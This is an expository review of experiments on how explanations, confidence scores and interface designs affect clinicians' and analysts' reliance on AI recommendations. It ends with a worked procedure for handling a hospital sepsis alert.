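When a model is wrong, it is especially easy to blame the explanation for harm caused by the prediction. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which the two effects can be separated. The researchers gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 scenarios based on five invented patients with major depression. Five scenarios had no recommendation. The other 12 came with a simulated model's choice of antidepressant, which was good in eight and poor in four.

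Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Feature-based explanations named four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. Rule-based explanations gave relevant prescribing advice, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

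Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose. Clinicians averaged 0.357 when they saw no recommendation.

| Explanation | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

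Jacobs and colleagues found that a poor recommendation with a feature-based explanation significantly lowered the score, from 0.357 with no recommendation to 0.262. A poor recommendation without an explanation lowered it to 0.298, so the recommendation itself accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.095 drop. The explanation may have added the rest, but that difference was not significant.

The rule-based explanations had the best score when the recommendations were poor. Fok and Weld's argument about verification would predict this ranking, because a clinician can check a prescribing rule against the patient's history, while a list of contributing factors gives her less to check. However, the differences are again small enough that they could be due to chance.

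Some of the poor recommendations misled clinicians, who also made little use of the good ones. Following a good recommendation would have earned a score of 1, but they averaged 0.384. Over all the scenarios with a recommendation, they scored 0.356, almost the same as they scored alone, while the simulated model would have scored 0.667. Clinicians may have been cautious partly because the researchers attributed each recommendation to a different model, so they couldn't learn how reliable any particular model was. The scoring was also strict, since several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient.

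### Radiologists and other doctors

Unlike the studies above, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared specialists in the task with other doctors. The researchers recruited 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it. Each doctor reviewed eight X-rays with a proposed diagnosis, and on half of them arrows pointed to the relevant area. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

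Arrows improved accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, which was not. The gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the researchers did not test that difference, so the results don't establish that non-specialists benefit more. The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were right about 95% of the time with AI advice and arrows. On the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably.

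All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a doctor's diagnosis as accurate whenever it agreed with the advice. The results would therefore have looked the same if the arrows had made doctors more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, Gaube and colleagues included some wrong advice, and doctors often failed to reject it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a pilot study, also used only correct advice, so its favourable result can't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

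A senior radiologist drew the arrows and no model produced the advice, so the arrows were not explanations in the usual sense either. The results show how doctors use perfectly placed arrows, which probably offer more help than a real heatmap would.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 doctors, about 60% of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice came with one of two kinds of explanation. One marked the important area on the patient's own X-ray, and the other compared the X-ray with typical examples of the diagnosis.

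| | Marked area | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the area helped doctors noticeably more than the other kind of explanation when the AI's advice was right, but made little difference when it was wrong. In those cases, doctors were wrong about three quarters of the time with either kind, so neither let most doctors see that the advice was wrong. The experiment didn't compare either kind with unexplained advice, so we can't tell how many of these errors doctors would have made without an explanation.

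In a wider review, Ud Din and colleagues reach a somewhat different view of explanation types. In several of the studies they examined, explanations based on examples or named medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better ratings. Attribution methods such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. By that standard, the insulin study has a high risk of bias, and the sonographer study narrowly avoids that rating.

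### Replacing real explanations with nonsense

If clinicians are checking explanations, they should react when an explanation makes no sense. He and colleagues tested this in ten further cases. They kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled its explanation, so that each contribution was attributed to the wrong factor. Experts confirmed that none of the resulting reasons fitted even a rare clinical situation. The researchers did not tell the eight clinicians that the explanations were false.

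The benefit of AI assistance shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience. He and colleagues conclude that poor explanations can do harm. But they give only a benefit score, which combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence in it, and do not report whether the clinicians noticed anything wrong or how far the doses changed.

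That leaves two interpretations. The clinicians may have believed the false reasons and changed a reasonable dose, which would mean that their check had failed. Or they may have seen that the reasons were absurd and become less sure of the dose, which would also lower the score. Losing confidence is the proper response to a nonsensical explanation when one doesn't know whether the dose is sound. To tell the two interpretations apart, researchers would have to report doses and confidence separately and ask the clinicians afterwards what they had noticed.

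The genuine explanations in this study came from a relative of SHAP that gives separate numbers to pairs of factors. On the sepsis panel, it would show lactate +0.20, age +0.10 and the two together +0.10. The researchers then added constraints that pushed the explanations toward medical expectations, an unusual step that bears on the result. After these changes, 81% of the factors that experts considered most important appeared among the explanation's top ten, up from 59%.

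In one case, staff had halved a patient's insulin before lunch and his blood sugar after lunch had gone up. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained version, it was a reason for a higher one. That is an improvement if the original explanation misrepresented the model. But if the model was lowering the dose for that reason, the constraint removed the only sign of the problem that a clinician could have seen. The experts judged the explanations by medical knowledge, so they couldn't tell which was the case.

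### Differences between individuals

Averages hide differences in how people respond to the same explanation. One participant in the sonographer study agreed with the model on 49% of images when shown only its estimates, and on 98% when also shown explanations. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model on every image at both stages, and one never agreed on much more than a third. Some participants' estimates became less accurate when they saw explanations.

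Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict who benefits from explanations. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not, but participants who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful tended to have improved. This was the only useful predictor, and a hospital could not use it to decide in advance who should see explanations. The researchers also tested many characteristics on ten people, which can easily produce a chance association.

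In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The AI's suggested doses influenced the doctors' prescriptions, but adding a simple feature attribution did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. These results do not strictly conflict with those of the other study, which measured accuracy rather than influence, but this larger study gives no support for trusting doctors' own reports.

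Eye tracking measures more directly whether a doctor examines an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2025), intensive-care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with explanations, and chose again. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. Apparently they could recognise a suspicious dose from the dose itself, and didn't then turn to the explanation to find out what had gone wrong.

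In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were also somewhat less accurate and more confident, and they rated the recommendations as more useful even though they followed them less. Familiarity was self-reported, so it may partly measure general self-assurance.

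The evidence on the effect of professional experience is mixed. Experience made no detectable difference among the ten sonographers, but junior clinicians gained more from the genuine insulin explanations and lost more from the shuffled ones, which suggests that they relied more on what they read. Less experienced child welfare workers also followed risk scores more closely than their senior colleagues did. Junior doctors may therefore show the largest benefit in an experiment with good advice and also be the most likely to be misled when the advice is bad.

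### Holding on to a first opinion

The psychiatrists' scores showed that failing to reject wrong advice is only half of the problem. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians ranged from trainees to subspecialists, and the material included MRI scans, electrocardiograms and X-rays.

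Clinicians' final decisions agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time. Agreement overstates how much clinicians depended on the AI, so Campagner and colleagues also measured how much the AI had improved their decisions. This index was highest for X-rays, at 0.27.

For MRI scans, the main obstacle was self-anchoring, which means keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. The odds of this mistake were 6.94 times the odds of changing from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. For example, if a doctor read 100 scans, kept her wrong answer on 20 and accepted a correction on 4, the odds would be 20 to 80 (0.25) and 4 to 96 (0.042), a ratio of 6.

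These doctors erred in the opposite direction from the clinicians who followed Jabbour's biased models. An explanation that made people more willing to accept advice would probably have helped the MRI readers and hurt Jabbour's clinicians. Results from one specialty are therefore a poor guide to another, even among experienced doctors. But the measures cover the AI system's overall influence, so we can't tell from them how much of it came from explanations.

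A similar limit applies to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which reports another simulation with six patients. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing what the AI suggested, which shows that predictions strongly affect what doctors do but is not evidence about explanations. The doctors' initial prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information about each patient. There was no significant correlation between how unusual a doctor's initial doses were and how well that doctor stopped unsafe advice.

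### Fraud analysts

Fraud review is one of the few fields outside medicine where researchers have tested explanations on working professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) had a handful of professional fraud analysts review real transactions with a model already in use. The analysts judged some transactions from the data alone, some from the data and the model's fraud score, and the rest from the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

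The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the transaction data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and each of the three kinds of explanation then recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. Someone who compared only the last two conditions would conclude that explanations work and miss that the analysts were better off without the system, at least if speed didn't matter. In the medical studies with good models, by contrast, clinicians became more accurate when they saw the prediction.

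Perhaps analysts were more likely to skip part of their own review when they saw the score, and went back to the data when they also saw an explanation. That would be a modest benefit, and it would not require the explanation to be faithful.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe et al., 2022) repeated the fraud study with a design closer to how such a system would be used, and did not find the same benefit. It found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods helped analysts do better than they could with the data and the score alone.

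Their comparison shows how much a finding about explanations can depend on seemingly minor choices, such as the metric. Accuracy counts every transaction equally, but a shop loses far more by approving a stolen card for a $2,000 laptop than for a $20 cable, and it also loses a sale whenever an analyst refuses an honest customer. If explanations helped analysts mainly with small purchases, accuracy could rise while the shop saved almost nothing.

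## Changes to the checking procedure

Most of the experiments so far compared people who saw an explanation with people who did not. A hospital can also keep the model and change what the doctor does with its predictions, for example by asking for her opinion before she sees an alert, or by giving her reasons to doubt the alert. Each change targets a particular failure and requires time or data that the hospital may not have.

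### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A doctor who first reads a prediction that a patient is at high risk of sepsis may notice mainly the signs that support it. If she has to commit to her own judgment before seeing the prediction, she can compare the two. This two-step procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that users have to think about the case before they can accept its advice. Other forms delay the advice or hide it until the user asks for it.

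The best-known test of having people answer before they see the AI's prediction is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that test who answered first overrelied on the AI less than people who saw the prediction and an explanation immediately, and also reported less trust in it. It also cites a study in which veterinary radiologists who gave their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI.

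Their own experiment had the opposite result. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The participants saw each student's grades, family background and debts, along with a prediction from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of the students. About half saw the prediction immediately, and the rest answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answers. Within each group, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

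The two-step procedure increased overreliance, with or without explanations. It multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, which would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 61%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's afterwards. The evidence is limited, since all participants saw the same four wrong predictions and had nothing at stake, but it is still a good reason not to assume that deciding first will prevent overreliance.

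A first answer probably protects users from the AI's mistakes only if they have good reason to keep it. In this experiment, participants' first answers were right 67% of the time and the AI was right 73%, so many participants may have had little reason to prefer their own answers. The doctors reading MRI scans, by contrast, tended to keep wrong first answers when the AI was right.

The two-step group took 16.4 minutes on average and the one-step group 13.8, so the extra step added only about ten seconds per student. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step procedure mainly for studying how users' judgement complements a model, because it shows when a prediction changes someone's mind. They think a single step may suit routine use better.

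A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the increase in overreliance, because reported trust was only weakly correlated with how often people agreed with the AI. The correlation was 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Trust was slightly higher with explanations in the two-step group and slightly lower with them in the one-step group, but explanations had no detectable effect on overreliance in either group.

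### Six interface designs

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of getting people to think about an AI's advice. In the study, 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes judged which of two meals would better keep blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs of meals, they chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, and finally saw one of six additions meant to make them think about that choice. Eighteen participants saw each addition.

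| Addition | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Written explanation | Reads why the AI preferred one meal |
| Labelled picture | Checks which foods the AI identified |
| Confidence levels | Compares the AI's confidence with an estimate of her own |
| Confidence ratings | Enters her own confidence and guesses the AI's |
| Questions | Considers AI-written questions about the meals |
| Track record | Compares her past results with the AI's on a chart |

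The paper is inconsistent about which additions improved accuracy. Its abstract lists written explanations, confidence levels and the track record. The results section reports gains from confidence levels and the labelled picture, but only a borderline gain from the track record. The discussion states that the picture did not help. Confidence levels are the only addition that the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy. Even that gain could partly reflect extra time, because the addition always came last and the researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers.

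In the paper's study, when the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). They switched to wrong advice about as readily as to right advice, although they had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### Arguments for and against the prediction

Tim Miller has proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. As *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the software would show the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. For the man with high lactate, the screen might list infection, seizure and dehydration, with the findings for and against each. The proposal targets one-sided explanations, and a doctor who already suspects sepsis would also see findings that don't fit that diagnosis.

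This change gives the doctor more to read and makes the decision harder, since she has to weigh the evidence herself. Arguments against an answer can also mislead, as they did in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. A screen that lists findings the doctor can confirm in the record should therefore be safer than one that lists arguments written by a language model.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a narrower version, in which software gives reasons for its prediction when users trust it too little and reasons against the prediction when they trust it too much. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from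 0 to 10.

Without any intervention, doctors' errors depended strongly on their trust in the AI. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then showed some participants three or four sentences supporting the prediction whenever their trust was 4 or lower. Others saw one or two reasons why the prediction might be wrong whenever their trust was above 8. Each kind of explanation reduced the error it targeted, and people's final answers became more accurate. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

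The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance. This is the largest of several effects, which ranged from 9% to 38% for supporting explanations. It covers only decisions that people made when their trust was low and their first answer differed from the AI's. The researchers measured inappropriate reliance in these decisions by adding the share of wrong predictions that people accepted to the share of right predictions that they rejected. The total can exceed 100%, and anyone who accepts advice regardless of whether it is right will score about 100%.

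The 38% is therefore not a reduction in the share of all decisions that were wrong. It is also unclear from the abstract whether it means 38 percentage points or 38% of the starting value, which can differ a lot. In a later test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the total fell from 83.5% to 68.2% when trust was very low or very high. That is 15 percentage points, or 18% of the starting value.

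A lower total of the two error rates also doesn't prove better discriminability. Suppose someone with a d′ of 0.5 is very reluctant to accept advice and has a criterion of 1. She rejects 77% of right predictions and accepts 11% of wrong ones, a total of 88%. If a supporting explanation moves her criterion to 0, she rejects 40% of right predictions and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Her total falls to 80%, although she is no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Moving people away from extreme levels of trust could explain part of the benefit, which would still be useful.

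The benefits were smaller when participants saw explanations with every prediction, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Waiting can also help, even without new information. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause after the prediction reduced errors when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

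A hospital would find the timing hard to copy, because the software needs an estimate of the user's trust before each case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier results, but their best estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.51. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which doctors rarely do. Software that selects arguments based on users' state of mind could also be used to manipulate them, so Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that it tracks their trust.

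Trust predicted behaviour much better here than in the student experiment, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer. But Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals. A trust rating can therefore predict the average behaviour of many users fairly well but still predict poorly what one doctor will do.

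### Evidence the user can read

If explanations help mainly by letting users verify an answer, software could show them the evidence directly. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people who each assessed eight factual claims. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two documents the model had used were one click away. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

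One group saw an explanation of the model's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no real explanation. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between groups were not significant. The d′ calculated from these averages is nearly equal across groups, at 0.98 without an explanation, 0.98 with an explanation of the verdict and 1.03 with an explanation of the uncertainty. Written explanations did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and they did not clearly increase overreliance.

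Explanations reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received one. Some participants may have used the explanation as a summary, which saves time but means trusting the model to report its sources correctly. Others compared the explanation with the documents and found errors in the model's reasoning.

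Every group could read the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. The main finding is that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach, since only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. But in a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues (2025), as Warren and colleagues describe it, participants clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. They still overrelied less on answers that listed sources. The study used sources chosen for their reliability, so the source names alone may have influenced participants.

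Warren and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues' finding that inconsistencies in an AI's output can reduce overreliance when users notice them. A doctor could look for these without specialist software. If a rationale gives the lactate as 4.0 in one sentence and calls it normal in the next, she has a reason to check the record. Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

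Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues left out the documents' sources, so some participants judged reliability by format and language, especially by whether a document contained statistics. In hospital software, each quoted finding should therefore link to the dated entry in the patient's record. Reading the evidence also takes time. In early trials without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. This makes sense when the evidence settles the question, but it means the AI saves them no effort.

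### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely a prediction is to be right, and a user can read it in a second. In the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, seeing these scores affected when people followed the model but did not make their decisions more accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the scores are misleading.

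One study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight of the 20, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence label matched whether its answer was correct, but by only 2 when it didn't. They tended to accept wrong answers labeled as confident and to keep their own wrong answers when the AI's correct answer was labeled as uncertain. Each condition used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in puzzle difficulty may have contributed.

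Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels well calibrated, but calibration normally describes a whole set of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 90%, about ten will be wrong. Each of those ten would count as miscalibrated in this experiment. Calibrating the scores therefore can't prevent confident errors, although it makes their frequency predictable.

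The sepsis model's 0.50 is already a score of this kind, but the doctor can rely on it only if the hospital has checked the model's scores against recorded outcomes for its own patients.

### Highlighting what the user does not already know

A panel that lists high lactate adds little if the doctor already suspected sepsis because of the lactate. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents attributions designed to point to information users have not yet used.

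The method starts with decisions that people made without the model, on cases whose outcomes are known. From these, the software estimates how much an ideal reasoner who knew people's decisions would gain by also knowing the model's prediction. It then divides that gain among the inputs the way SHAP divides a risk score, and highlights the inputs with the largest shares.

In a preregistered experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's estimate. The researchers relabelled two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. People could make little use of these two facts, but one of the two models could use them.

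People's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only that model's estimates. Adding an ordinary SHAP explanation made no visible difference (5.88 points), but when the display also included the new highlights, error fell by 6.94 points. A second model was about as accurate but did not use the disguised facts. When people saw its estimates with the highlights, error fell by 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all three versions of the display. The highlights seem to have helped only when the model had substantial information that people lacked.

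Guo and colleagues built this gap into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The experiment measured average error, not whether people caught bad estimates. In the hospital, the method might highlight the hour of the blood test, since doctors rarely consider it. But the method would need a record of decisions that doctors made without the model, which the hospital can't easily collect once everybody sees the alerts.

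Users may also have information that the model lacks. Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests as the measure of heart disease. The reports and the models' predictions each contained useful information that the other didn't. A doctor therefore has good reason to look beyond the inputs on the panel, though this analysis doesn't show how well she would combine what she finds with the prediction.

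### A procedure for the sepsis alert

These results suggest a five-step procedure for the doctor who receives the sepsis alert. None of the studies tested the steps together, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Failure it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before the alert | Letting the alert settle the question | Experiments conflict |
| Confirm the decisive inputs | A swapped sample or wrong entry | Experiments on easily checked answers; inference for sepsis |
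| Seek evidence the model did not use | A missing cause, such as a seizure | Inference |
| Consult the tested error rate for similar patients | Misjudging how often such alerts are right | Experiments on confidence scores; inference for error rates by patient group |
| Record the reason for accepting or overriding | Repeating mistakes that nobody notices | Inference |

The first step has to come before any alert, because an alert reveals the prediction. The best time is when staff order the blood test. Suppose the 78-year-old man arrives confused after a collapse. The doctor orders a lactate test and notes that sepsis is possible but less likely than not. The note takes a few seconds. It may not stop her from relying too much on the alert, but it shows later whether the alert changed her mind.

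The alert then appears with a score of 0.50, and the panel lists lactate and age. She confirms that the sample is his, that it reached the laboratory promptly, and that the lactate was 4.0. Checks as quick as these reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but a correct lactate result doesn't show that he has sepsis.

Next she looks for evidence the model didn't have, which is the step most likely to change her decision. The patient's temperature and blood pressure are normal, and she finds no source of infection. She asks the ambulance crew what happened, and they describe a seizure half an hour before the blood test. She should adjust her estimate for the seizure and the normal blood pressure but not for his age, which the score already includes.

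She then checks the hospital's own test of the model, which covered patients whose records were not used to train it. Among 100 alerts with similar scores in patients over 75, 52 were right. If there had been only a few such alerts, a figure for a wider group of patients would have been more useful. The test did not count patients who had just had seizures separately, so 52% is probably too high for this man. The track-record chart in the meal experiment is the closest of these designs to this step, and its effect on accuracy was uncertain.

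She decides to take blood cultures, withhold antibiotics for now and repeat the lactate in two hours. She records, "Alert overridden: witnessed seizure, normal blood pressure, no source of infection." If his blood pressure were dangerously low, she should start treatment at once and finish the checks afterwards.

The note takes her perhaps half a minute, and tired staff may start to enter the same phrase every time. Once the hospital knows the outcomes, it can use the notes to count how often overrides for each reason were right. Immediate feedback helped students resist the misleading assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but a hospital would still have to find out whether a monthly summary helps. It could introduce the procedure on randomly chosen wards and compare them with the other wards on missed cases of sepsis, unnecessary antibiotics and time to treatment.
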